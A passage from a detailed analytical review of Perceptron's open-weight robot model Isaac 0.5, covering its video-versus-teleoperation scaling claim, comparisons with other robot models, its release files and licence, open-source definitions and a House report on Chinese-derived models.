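| Hours of general video | Hours of teleoperation needed | Extra video per teleoperation hour saved in this step | Illustrative cost of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,900 | – | $590,000 |
| 10,000 | about 990 | 1.8 hours | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | about 170 | 110 hours | $27,000 |
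| 1,000,000 | 28 | 6,500 hours | $103,000 |

The first tenfold increase in video is worth buying at almost any price. At these prices, the last one spends $90,000 on video to avoid about $14,000 of teleoperation. On a straight contour, the cheapest mixture is the one where spending on video equals 0.77 times spending on teleoperation. A million hours of video would meet that condition only if an hour of teleoperation cost about 46,000 times as much as an hour of video. With teleoperation at $100 an hour, video would have to cost a fifth of a cent an hour, which wouldn't cover the computation.

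A company that sells or gives away a model can answer that it pays for the video only once. If 50 factories share that cost and each records its own teleoperation, the million-hour mixture costs each of them about $4,800, compared with $16,900 for the 100,000-hour mixture. This may be the best commercial argument for Isaac. However, it assumes that the contour also applies to the data a factory needs to fine-tune a finished model for a new arm, whereas Perceptron's experiment varied the mixtures used to train the original model.

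Perceptron's own cost model adds the cost of acquiring data to the cost of training and plots action loss against the total budget. The text of the card doesn't give prices or name the cheapest mixture, so readers can't compare the model line by line with the table above. Perceptron presents the scaling law as a way to decide when another tenfold increase in video is worthwhile and when more robot data matters more, which is a more careful claim than the 210-fold figure alone suggests.

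### Where the endpoints come from

Perceptron doesn't say which parts of the contour it measured and which it extrapolated. The teleoperation figures probably aren't the amounts used in actual training runs. A team planning a grid of runs would pick round amounts such as 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, and a run with 28 hours would be unlikely to reach a loss of exactly 2.50. Reading values off a curve between runs is normal and fairly safe. It would be much riskier if the largest runs used only 100,000 hours of video and the values beyond that came from the formula. The released model did train on a million hours, so a run of that size was possible, but repeating it for several mixtures at 36 billion parameters would have been expensive.

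The straight line is an assumption too. A formula like the one Aghajanyan's team fitted at Meta, with video and teleoperation as its two terms, would be

L = E + A/V^α + B/T^β

where E is again the loss that no amount of data removes. This gives a curved contour. With both exponents set to 0.13, that team's value for images, a contour through Perceptron's two endpoints passes through 360 hours of teleoperation at 10,000 hours of video and 75 at 100,000. The first tenfold increase then cuts the teleoperation 16-fold and the last cuts it less than threefold.

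The same formula shows that the reduction may differ greatly from one contour to another. Cutting the removable part of the loss by a further fifth raises the teleoperation needed from 28 hours to about 310 with a million hours of video, and to 2.3 million hours with 1,000 hours of video. The reduction is then more than 7,000-fold. These numbers depend on exponents borrowed from images, so they are not a forecast for Isaac. But unless Perceptron's contours are straight and parallel, the figure of 210 applies only at a loss of 2.50.

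A larger gap is that Perceptron gives the hours of general video and teleoperation at each endpoint, but not the hours of egocentric video and UMI data. If both mixtures contained thousands of hours of UMI recordings, the model only had to learn the particulars of real arms from the 28 hours of teleoperation. Such quantities are realistic, since *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a policy pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data. If the mixtures contained no UMI data, the result would be far more surprising, because 28 hours spread evenly over 35 robot systems is 48 minutes for each.

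It is also unclear whether every version trained for equally long. If each one went through its data once, the million-hour version trained for much longer, and some of the gain could have come from the extra computation rather than the extra video.

### Experiments by other teams

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of egocentric video, avoids several of these problems. It kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of roughly 1,850 hours. Every version was trained on the same amount of robot data and for the same number of updates. The study did this for two kinds of policy, a VLA and a world-action model, which predicts future video together with the robot's movements.

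On held-out recordings of a real two-handed robot, a hundredfold increase in human video cut the error in predicting the wrist's position by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world-action model. On recordings from a simulated kitchen, the reductions were 14.6% and 9.6%. The direction of the effect is consistent with Perceptron's account in all four cases. Predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in tracking human hands obscure these fine movements, and that robot hands need different adjustments from human hands once they touch an object.

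That limitation is a problem for general video, which usually lacks close-up views of hands and estimates of their positions. The footage in *EgoStudy* had both, and the robot still learned little about its fingers from it.

The choice of footage may matter more than the number of hours. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a varied mixture of human video with a similar amount from a single dataset, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high, though they caution that part of the gap reflects a difference in robot supervision. The effect of the hundredfold increase in volume looks small by comparison. Perceptron's axis shows only the number of hours, but a million hours of traffic camera footage would presumably help Isaac less than a million hours of people handling objects.

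Dyna Robotics, another robotics company, has tested human data up to the same million hours. According to gmagazine, an online magazine, it trained on nested sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours, each with the same proportions from every source, and scored them all on a separate 100-hour set. The error followed

error = 0.0691 · D^−0.018

where D is the amount of data. The improvement continued all the way to a million hours, but the exponent is tiny, and a thousand times as much data lowered the error by only about 12%.

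Because the curve is so flat, lowering the error by 1% takes about 74% more data, which makes small improvements look dramatic when converted into hours. If Isaac's loss responded as weakly to teleoperation, a 210-fold difference in hours would correspond to a difference of about 10% in loss. Perceptron could show how much the video helped by reporting the loss of a version trained on 1,000 hours of video and 28 hours of teleoperation. A loss of 2.75 would mean that the million hours of video improved prediction modestly, while a loss of 5 would mean the improvement was very large.

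Experiments that count completed tasks also favour more human video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model pretrained on 100 to 50,000 hours of egocentric video. Its success rate followed

SR = a + b · log₁₀ H

where H is the number of hours. The formula explained 97% of the variation in tests with unfamiliar scenes and 96% in a second set of unfamiliar conditions. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so the step from 5,000 to 50,000 hours helps as much as the step from 500 to 5,000 and needs ten times the footage. The line has to bend eventually, since no robot succeeds more than 100% of the time.

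*HumanScale* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's EgoScale also found a log-linear law, using more than 20,000 hours of human video with the hand and wrist movements converted for a robot. In *HumanScale*'s own experiment on sorting fruit and vegetables, egocentric pretraining gave an action loss about 2.4 times lower than no pretraining. *HumanScale* also found that carefully selected human video can beat an equal amount of robot data for pretraining. That is a far better ratio than 170 to one, but it applies to selected footage of hands at work.

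### Robot data that makes video useful

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, poses almost the same question as Perceptron: how much data for a particular task can a company save by pretraining on more data of other kinds? Generalist, a robotics company, had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling things in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. It pretrained models on different portions of them, fine-tuned the models on 16 sets of tasks and fitted

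L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of pretraining recordings, and D_c and α are constants. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16 sets.

The company then tested the models on real robots in blind comparisons. When fine-tuned on 5.6 hours of task data, about 1% of what the company had, models with more pretraining completed more tasks. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, still needed the full pretraining and all of the more than 550 hours of task data. Generalist AI's results therefore support the idea that broad data can replace some task-specific data, but not that a few hours of task data are enough. The broad data also consisted of manipulation recordings that included the movements, so it is closer to UMI and teleoperation data than to general video.

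Generalist also found that its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If Perceptron ran its grid on small models to save money, an hour of video could replace a different amount of robot data for the full Isaac, possibly more.

Evidence from Physical Intelligence complicates the idea that human video can replace robot data. The company compared policies with no pretraining, with half of the pretraining data, and with all of it plus recordings from other robots. As the pretraining became more diverse, the network's internal representations of human and robot footage overlapped more, and policies with greater overlap tended to do better on generalisation tests. Pretraining on data from many robots apparently lets a policy connect a human hand with a gripper instead of treating the two as unrelated.

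If that is right, human video is useful partly because of robot data, so a developer can't keep removing robot data and expect video to replace it. Perceptron's endpoint with 28 hours of teleoperation seems to contradict this. The missing figures for UMI and egocentric data could reconcile the two results, because those recordings might help the model relate human hands to robot grippers, as diverse robot data did for Physical Intelligence.

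### Whether equal loss means equal skill

Perceptron doesn't define the units of its loss, but the loss probably measures errors in predicting FAST tokens. If it were the flow-matching error, the obvious alternative, an average of 2.50 would be worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of at most about 2 per number, provided the commands lie between −1 and 1. As a token error in natural logarithms, 2.50 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens (e^2.5 ≈ 12), out of the 2,048 in the vocabulary.

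It is hard to judge how good that is, because this measure counts an error in the main sweep of an arm the same as an error in a slight correction. A factory manager can't tell from 2.50 whether the robot puts 90% of boxes on the right belt or 20%.

There is decent evidence that success rises as loss falls when a team changes only the amount of data. In the simulated kitchen, the VLA trained by Yuan and colleagues improved from completing 38.3% of tasks to 43.8% as its prediction error fell, and the world-action model improved from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 attempts per version, those gains are 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain could be luck, but both models improved, and Generalist's tests on real robots show the same pattern.

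Perceptron's contour joins models that reached the same loss with very different mixes of video and robot data. The 210-fold figure is useful to a robot owner only if those models do the job equally well, and they may not. *EgoStudy* suggests that video mostly helps a robot get its wrist to the right place, while teleoperation records the moment of contact in the robot's own commands. So two models could have the same average error even if one is slightly off along the whole path and the other is accurate until the gripper closes, in which case the second would drop more boxes.

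The best pretraining dataset can depend on the measure used. Generalist AI compared eight datasets by prediction error and by reverse KL divergence, which compares the spread of movements a model might produce with the recorded one. For practical applications, the dataset with the worst prediction error had the best reverse KL score. Generalist found that models with low scores on both measures tend to fine-tune better on demonstrations, while a high prediction error with a low reverse KL can help later training by trial and error. Choosing by prediction error alone would therefore have ruled out a dataset that may be useful for that later training.

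A simple, direct test would be for Perceptron to train one model on each endpoint mixture, confirm that both reach 2.50, and have them do the same jobs on the same arm. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, has a suitable scoring method. It divides a task into subgoals and records, for each one, whether the policy got into position to attempt it, whether it completed it, and whether it needed a retry. If the video-heavy model got into position as often as the other but needed more retries, it would have learned what to do from its million hours of video, but not how to grasp.

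The model card doesn't describe such a comparison. The team would need about 400 attempts per model to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. At two minutes each, the 800 attempts for two models would take about 27 hours on one robot, slightly less than the 28 hours of teleoperation in the video-heavy mixture.

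## Test results and comparison with other models

Perceptron tested Isaac 0.5 on video understanding, spatial grounding (finding the place in an image that a phrase describes), held-out action prediction and closed-loop robot control. The text of the model card includes no scores for these tests and doesn't name the benchmarks. For the robot tests, it also omits the tasks, the number of attempts and whether the robots were real or simulated.

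The model card has a chart of perception results, a table of features, and links to a technical report and a code repository. Perceptron says the repository includes evaluation code, task definitions and inventories of robot runs, which should help other teams repeat the tests.

### The four areas

For video understanding, the nearest published results are those of Perceptron's closed model, Mk1. They are a poor guide to Isaac, because Isaac also had to learn robot movements and may have lost some of its skill with images in the process. It would be more useful to compare Isaac's score with that of the Qwen model it probably started from. If the robot training made Isaac worse at understanding video, a warehouse that only wants answers about its camera footage would have little reason to prefer Isaac to the Qwen model, which it could download instead.

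The closest comparison for spatial grounding is the 18.7-billion-parameter model with null experts that Perceptron's researchers described in January, which averaged 76.4 on pointing tests. Isaac is about twice as large and uses the same kind of routing, so a similar score would not be surprising. But pointing tests usually accept any point on the right object, so a model can pass them and still choose a bad place to grasp a large carton.

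The only number for held-out action prediction is the loss of 2.50 at which Perceptron compared data mixtures, and the company doesn't present it as the released model's score. A loss for the released model would also be hard to compare with other companies' figures, because it depends on how the tokenizer divides up a movement. Suppose two models predict the same action chunk equally well, each with a total error of 75. If the first writes the chunk in 30 tokens and the second in 50, the first has a loss of 2.5 per token and the second has a loss of 1.5, only because it uses more tokens.

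Closed-loop results would matter most to a robot owner, and success rates would need to be reported with the number of attempts. In NVIDIA's example, a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. Robot teams often run 10 or 20 attempts per task, and eight successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

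### The chart of score against computation

Perceptron's chart plots perception scores against the computation needed to produce an answer, in trillions of arithmetic operations. Higher scores are further up and cheaper answers are further left. A result sits on the frontier if no other result in the chart beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. In symbols, a model with score s and computation c is off the frontier if some other model has

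s′ ≥ s and c′ ≤ c, with at least one of the two strictly better.

In an invented example, one model scores 80 and needs 90 trillion operations, a second scores 72 and needs 10 trillion, and a third scores 70 and needs 30 trillion. The first two are on the frontier. The third is not, because the second is more accurate and needs fewer operations. The second still scores eight points below the first, so a company that needs the most accurate answer would not choose it. The model that needs the fewest operations in such a chart is nearly always on the frontier, however badly it scores, because only a model that needs equally few operations and scores higher could displace it.

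Plotting scores against computation favours a mixture of experts. Isaac probably needs roughly 10 trillion operations for an input of 1,600 tokens, while a conventional network with 27 billion parameters would need about 86 trillion. Isaac is therefore far to the left of such a network on the chart and can be on the frontier with a lower score. Needing less computation is an advantage for a robot that has to check its cameras constantly. But the chart's horizontal axis leaves out memory, and a mixture of experts does not reduce memory use.

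The vertical axis is harder to interpret. Perceptron plots each score "relative to the best comparator in each family" but doesn't explain in the caption whether a family is a group of benchmarks or a series of models. Relative scores can make a model look better than it is when the comparators are weak. With GPT-5m as the comparator, Mk1's relative score on RefSpatialBench would be 8, mostly because GPT-5m was so bad at pointing.

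Perceptron circles the Isaac results that lie on the chart's frontier, which suggests that some don't. The chart covers only perception, so it can't be used to judge whether Isaac can put a carton on the correct belt.

### The feature table

The September version of the card compares Isaac with seven other models. These are the main columns:

| Model | Robots in training | Observation steps | Trained for real-time chunking | Takes past commands | Non-robot video | Open source |
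|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac 0.5 | 35 | 1–3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| π0.5 | About 7 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-VLA | About 10 | 1+ | No | No | Yes | No |
| LingBot-VLA | 9 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| MolmoAct2 | About 5 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmolVLA | 1 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Octo | 25 datasets | 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenVLA | Not reported | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

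Qwen-VLA comes from Alibaba, LingBot-VLA from Robbyant, MolmoAct2 from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolVLA from Hugging Face. Isaac has the only "Yes" in each of the columns for real-time chunking, past commands and mistake modelling. The table above omits the mistake modelling column.

None of the table's columns measures performance, and several make the other models look further behind than they are. The first column counts robots for some models but datasets for Octo. The "No" for π0.5 under real-time chunking is correct, since Physical Intelligence didn't train it for that, but Black and colleagues ran π0.5 with real-time chunking on real robots without retraining it. One entry instead favors π0.5 by crediting it with non-robot video, although the web data in the π0.5 paper consisted of images with text.

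The table also omits Being-H0.5, which was trained on 30 kinds of robot and would come close to Isaac in the first column.

On 27 August, the table also had a row for Physical Intelligence's π0.7, but it was gone by 8 September. π0.7 is closed and the table's heading refers to open models, which is a fair reason to drop it, but that reason would also apply to Qwen-VLA, which stayed. Whatever Perceptron's motive, the change left Isaac as the only model credited with mistake modelling, the third column in which it is the only one credited.

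### What these features do for other robots

Other teams' models provide good evidence for some of Isaac 0.5's features. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the robotics company GigaAI that was trained on more than 37,000 hours of recordings from 16 kinds of robot and other sources. The paper compares matched versions of the policy with and without a short history of images. The version that used only the current image got stuck repeating an action because the scene looked the same at two stages of the task. The version with a history got out of the loop and continued the task. The paper illustrates only one such case and doesn't report how often the problem occurs, but a box-packing robot could easily encounter it too.

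GigaBrain-0.7 also has a separate network that predicts an image of the next goal and estimates whether the task is progressing. Its developers fed these predictions to the policy and measured the effect on real robots:

| Task | No predictions | Goal image | Progress estimate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping a gift | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Sorting cubes | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Folding clothes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

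On the clothes task, where every version succeeded, the average time fell from 107 seconds to 75. With 10 to 20 attempts in a typical test, the differences in cube sorting could be luck, but the gift-wrapping difference is too large for that. Isaac also estimates task progress, so this is encouraging for Perceptron. But GigaBrain's policy receives the estimates as an input while it works, whereas Perceptron describes percept prediction as a training task for the backbone and doesn't mention feeding the predictions back to the part that moves the arm.

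Learning from mistakes is more common than Perceptron's table suggests, because the table omits at least two models that do it. HyVLA-0.5, another VLA, learns from pairs of recordings, one of a failure and one of the correction, according to Ye and colleagues. GigaBrain-0.7 learns from its own failed runs and from people who step in when it gets stuck. The table does include LingBot-VLA, but its "No" for non-robot video is correct only for the first version. The second version was trained on about 60,000 hours of data that included egocentric human recordings.

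One of GigaAI's experiments suggests that Isaac's size, 36 billion parameters, isn't enough to show that it is good at controlling robots. GigaAI built its policy on three different vision-language models and tested each version on real robots. The smallest version, with 3.5 billion parameters and Google's PaliGemma2 as its backbone, folded shirts in 30% of attempts. The versions with Qwen3.5 (5 billion) and Google's Gemma 4 (8.5 billion) never succeeded. In picking fruit, the Qwen version succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 88% for PaliGemma2 and 92% for Gemma 4. Isaac also has a Qwen-family backbone, but the experiment doesn't show that Qwen models in general are worse at control, because the versions differed in image resolution as well as size. Perceptron also trained Isaac on far more data.

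How the vision-language model connects to the movement part also made a large difference. With PaliGemma2, a policy that linked the two at every layer through shared attention picked fruit in 88% of attempts and took 0.221 seconds per run. A policy whose movement part used only the final layer's output succeeded in 40% of attempts and took 0.073 seconds. Isaac's backbone passes its states to the Flow expert, but the card doesn't specify from which layers. If they come from the last layer alone, GigaAI's results suggest that Isaac may be faster but less successful at its tasks than it would be with links at every layer.

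GigaAI also tested its model straight after pretraining, without demonstrations of the specific tasks. Across three demanding tasks on a two-armed AgileX robot, the model averaged 63.3% in familiar settings and 26.7% in unfamiliar ones. On GigaAI's own humanoid, the averages were 58.3% and 13.3%. GigaAI reported these low scores for its own model, and buyers can use them to estimate how much fine-tuning to expect, which they can't do from Perceptron's charts.

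### Newer open models

The open models released in the three months after Isaac came with results on robot control. Several are world-action models, which predict video as well as movements. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters, pretrained mainly on video, along with images and audio. In September, the model set a record on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated household tasks, and ran up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model.

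The record lasted less than two months. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that Praxis-1, a mixture of experts with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action and 36.8% for NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano. If FLUX 3 Action also had 1,200 attempts, it had about 40 fewer successes than Praxis-1, a difference that could be due to chance.

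Both models learned largely from video, so their results support Perceptron's view that video helps with control. But both predict pixels, an approach Perceptron rejected in favour of compact percepts. Without a score for Isaac on the same test, it isn't possible to tell which approach works better.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November, sets a higher standard for learning from few demonstrations. Its training data included 100,000 hours of first-person video. According to Docca, it averaged 71% success over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, but this is weak evidence of reliability because Docca doesn't report the number of attempts. A robot with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

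Isaac most needs to match the 71% and 95% figures, but Perceptron hasn't reported how many demonstrations the finished model needs to learn a new task.

### Tests by outsiders

RoboLab would be a good test for comparing Isaac with these models. NVIDIA, which runs it, reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots. The test is hard, and on the June 2026 leaderboard π0 succeeded in only 27 of 420 attempts on one group of tasks and 1 of 220 on another.

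That leaderboard predates Isaac, so Isaac's absence from it isn't evidence of how well it performs. Black Forest Labs later wrote that its 7-billion-parameter model had less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. That was probably not Isaac, which has more than five times as many parameters as Black Forest Labs' model. Runway says Praxis-1 beats every open-weight VLA on the leaderboard, so if Isaac was listed there in November, it scored below 46.2%, but more likely nobody had entered it. Perceptron mentions no result on RoboLab, RoboArena or RoboChallenge, another programme that tests policies on real robots.

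Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, began testing robot control in the autumn, first with physical arms. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a second test, in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes. The format suits models that write programs more than policies that output joint movements, so it would be an odd test for Isaac. Language models could still be a different kind of competitor, because one that can write working control code from five practice runs needs no teleoperation data.

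User reports were just as scarce in the first days. On 28 August, two days after the announcement, the only entry on Isaac's Hugging Face discussion page was a closed one for Perceptron's own upload of the model. By 8 September, Hugging Face showed 463 downloads.

### The claim to be first

Perceptron says that, to its knowledge, Isaac is the first open model at the frontier of video understanding, embodied reasoning (reasoning about physical scenes and tasks) and robot control. Earlier models had combined parts of this. In 2025, π0.5, which Perceptron's table lists as open, could choose a subtask and carry it out. By June 2026, the model in *Galaxea G0.5* could also draw boxes around the relevant objects before producing movements. GigaBrain-0.7 combined planning, prediction and control in August, but it divides them among several networks, and GigaAI had promised to release the weights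 but had not yet done so.

Isaac adds broad video understanding to the same network that handles control, and anyone can download its parameters. That combination looks unusual among the models in Perceptron's table, and Perceptron may well have been the first to offer it at this size.

To be at the "frontier", Isaac would have to be among the best at all three, but the card's only evidence is a perception chart that gives computation as much weight as accuracy. For control, there is no success rate to compare with those published for π0.5. The card therefore doesn't support the claim that Isaac is at the frontier of robot control, or the claim that it is first at all three.

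Isaac also has newer open competition in perception. Ai2's *Molmo 3*, which has 4 or 8 billion parameters, handles video, pointing and reasoning about physical scenes. Ai2 released its training data along with the weights and code. A team that already has software to move its robot arm and wants a model to interpret camera images could start with Molmo 3.

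## What was released and what was withheld

Nobody outside Perceptron could run Isaac 0.5 when the company announced it on 26 August 2026. The model card of 27 August listed the weights (the trained parameters) as coming soon. Perceptron had uploaded them by 28 August, and by 8 September it had revised the card and added installation instructions. There is no sign of a later or corrected version, or of a published model derived from Isaac, between then and early December. Teams that fine-tune Isaac for their own robot arms may keep the result private, which the licence allows.

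### The files

Perceptron split the release between two places. The parameters are on Hugging Face, and most of the code is in a separate repository on GitHub. In September, Perceptron listed these items:

| Item | Location |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters, in 42 files | Hugging Face |
| Settings for the Flow and FAST outputs | Hugging Face |
| Output formats for text, pointing, tracking and task state | Hugging Face |
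| Technical report | Hugging Face |
| Code for action training, fine-tuning and running the model | GitHub |
| Policy server and LeRobot integration | GitHub |
| Evaluation code, task definitions and inventories of robot runs | GitHub |
| Separate base model | Not listed |
| Training videos and robot recordings | Not listed |

The policy server is a program that runs Isaac on one computer, receives a robot's camera images and sends back action chunks, so the small computer attached to an arm doesn't have to hold a 36-billion-parameter network.

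In its August card, Perceptron had promised both a base version and one that can produce movements. By September, it listed only "checkpoint weights" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters). It may have dropped or postponed the base version. Perceptron did publish a base version of Isaac 0.1, so the omission is a step back.

With the base version, an outside team could compare it with the finished model and measure whether learning to move robots had made Isaac worse at understanding video. A team with its own robot recordings could also start from the base and try a different method of action training. With only the finished model, that team has to start from weights that Perceptron's action training has already changed.

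Perceptron lists code for action training and fine-tuning, but none for training the backbone on general video or extracting percepts from later frames. The repository's "reproduction guides" may cover some of this. Without the percept code, an outside team would have to guess how Perceptron turned a million hours of footage into training examples.

### Running Isaac

Most open-weight models run in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading and using neural networks. Isaac 0.1 did, and a developer could try it with a few lines of code. Perceptron's instructions also covered vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving a model to many users.

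Perceptron released Isaac 0.5's parameters with code for Transformers and a package for LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for training and running robot policies. By 8 September, however, the company had warned that the model did not yet work directly in Transformers or in the standard version of LeRobot. Users had to install a specific version of Perceptron's own repository (be6507b), rather than the latest one, then switch the copy of LeRobot inside it to another fixed version and install an exact list of supporting software.

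Because the versions are fixed, two laboratories that follow the instructions will run the same code. If their robots behave differently, they can look for the cause in the cameras or the arms. But fixed versions also make users depend on Perceptron for maintenance. A factory whose new graphics card needs newer supporting software must either test that software itself or wait for Perceptron to approve it. A team that already uses LeRobot for other policies would need a second installation for Isaac, though it could run that on a separate machine and connect through the policy server.

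### Two licences

Perceptron released Isaac 0.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose, modify it, and share or sell the result. A warehouse operator could fine-tune Isaac for 200 robot arms without paying Perceptron or telling anyone. A robot maker could build a modified Isaac into its product and keep the new parameters secret.

The licence's conditions apply mainly to those who distribute the model. They must include a copy of the licence, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. They may not use Perceptron's trademarks as their own. The licence also covers any Perceptron patents that the model would infringe, but a user who files a patent suit over the model loses that protection.

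Isaac 0.1 had a much more restrictive licence, Creative Commons CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires credit to the author and forbids commercial use. The website Openflows notes that this restricted commercial deployment of a model whose obvious uses, such as detecting defects, were commercial. A university could adapt Isaac 0.1 for research, but a manufacturer needed a separate agreement to inspect its own products with it. The licence also didn't cover patents.

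For a factory, the change of licence may matter as much as any improvement in the model, but it still leaves the user with two risks. Apache 2.0 comes without a warranty, so a company whose robot arm damages a customer's parcel can't expect Perceptron to pay. Perceptron can also license only the rights it holds, so if the owner of a video objected to its use in training, the licence would not settle the dispute.

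### Open weights and open data

Users can't judge that second risk, because Perceptron declined to name the sources of its training data. The public can inspect the parameters and the published code, but not the million hours of video or the robot recordings. Some coverage of the launch wrongly said that anyone could inspect the training materials.

Perceptron's list includes "data manifests", which could mean an inventory of the training data. But elsewhere on the card, the company calls its manifests "runtime manifests", so they may only describe the format the model requires for a robot's data.

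Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such data private. Robot recordings from a partner's warehouse may show its products and staff, and a company that has paid for 100,000 hours of robot experience is unlikely to want to give it to competitors. Naming the sources of a million hours of video could also invite lawsuits. Perceptron could avoid most of these problems by describing the data without publishing it, which is roughly what the best-known definition of open-source AI requires.

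The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its definition for AI in October 2024. A system qualifies if anyone can use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer has to provide three things:

- the parameters, on terms that allow those freedoms
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data
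- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The last requirement covers where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and where others can get any part that is public or for sale. The developer doesn't have to publish data it can't legally share. Some open-source advocates objected to this exception when the definition came out, because a description is a poor substitute for the data for anyone trying to repeat the training.

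Isaac 0.5 meets the requirement for parameters. It only partly meets the requirement for code, unless the repository also contains the programs for video training and percept extraction. It clearly fails the requirement for data, because Perceptron discloses only four totals (hours of video, hours of robot experience, robot systems and tokens), which is far too little information to rebuild the model.

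By this definition, Isaac is open-weight but not open-source. It also doesn't meet the stricter definition in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper counts a model as fully open-source only if its developer releases the code, the training data and the weights.

Perceptron mostly calls Isaac 0.5 "open", which is fair, but lists it as "open source" in its comparison table. It also lists π0.5 as open source, although Physical Intelligence has not published that model's private robot recordings in full. In the table, the term seems to mean little more than that people can download the model. Perceptron used the term even more loosely for Isaac 0.1, whose ban on commercial use broke the first condition of the definition.

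### What outsiders can check

Any well-equipped laboratory could now measure many of the figures missing from the model card, even without the training data. It could time Isaac on its own hardware, count how many experts each token uses on average, and have the same arm do the same job once with FAST tokens and once with the Flow expert. It could also hide the past commands or the older images from the model and see whether the robot does worse.

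Outsiders could probably also find out which Qwen model Isaac started from by comparing the parameters of Isaac's backbone, layer by layer, with those of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Further training changes a network's parameters but usually leaves them far closer to their starting values than to those of an unrelated network. A close match would therefore show that Perceptron kept Alibaba's trained parameters as well as the design.

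The release isn't enough to check the claim that video can replace most teleoperation. That claim rests on a grid of models trained on different mixtures, but Perceptron lists only one set of parameters for download, so outsiders can't test how a model with 1,000 hours of video would have performed. Another team could train its own grid on public footage, but if it found a 20-fold reduction instead of a 210-fold one, nobody could tell whether Perceptron was wrong or had better video. This is a serious obstacle because Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of human footage can change the prediction error several times over.

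Perceptron could remove much of the doubt without publishing any video. A table listing each run's final loss and the hours of each kind of data it used would let others fit their own contours. Releasing a few of the smaller models from the grid would let them test whether models with the same loss are equally skilled on a robot.

Keeping the training data secret also makes good benchmark scores harder to trust. Many tests of video understanding use clips from the internet, and a million hours of general video could easily include some of them. A model that trained on a clip has an advantage in answering questions about it. Developers can filter out the test clips, but Perceptron doesn't say whether it did, and outsiders can't search the training set to check.

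### The House report on Chinese models

Perceptron, an American company, built Isaac on a Qwen-family backbone from Alibaba, and the use of Chinese models is politically disputed in the United States. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. When their investigation began in April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba as one of the developers of concern.

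Garbarino and Moolenaar compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue in the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

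The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairs also want a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the components of an AI system. To give companies an alternative, they propose an American open-weight initiative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they also asked the president to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to have government agencies use their products.

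The chairs' concern extends to derived models, since they warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of its origin. Isaac fits only part of that description, because Perceptron disclosed the Qwen connection on the model's page from the start.

The proposed ban is less certain to extend as far. Smalley summarises it as applying to "China-developed models", which a procurement officer could take to mean either only Alibaba's own releases or also anything that contains their parameters. The second reading would affect many products. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to longform.social, which cites *Two Loops*. Perceptron's "Qwen-family" would be an incomplete entry in an AI bill of materials because it doesn't identify the model or version.

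A committee report has no legal force. Most warehouses do no federal work, but one that packs orders for a government agency could fall under a contracting ban. Isaac's perception and control both depend on its Qwen backbone, so the warehouse couldn't comply by removing it. It would have to fine-tune another model on its own demonstrations or wait for Perceptron to retrain Isaac on a different base model.

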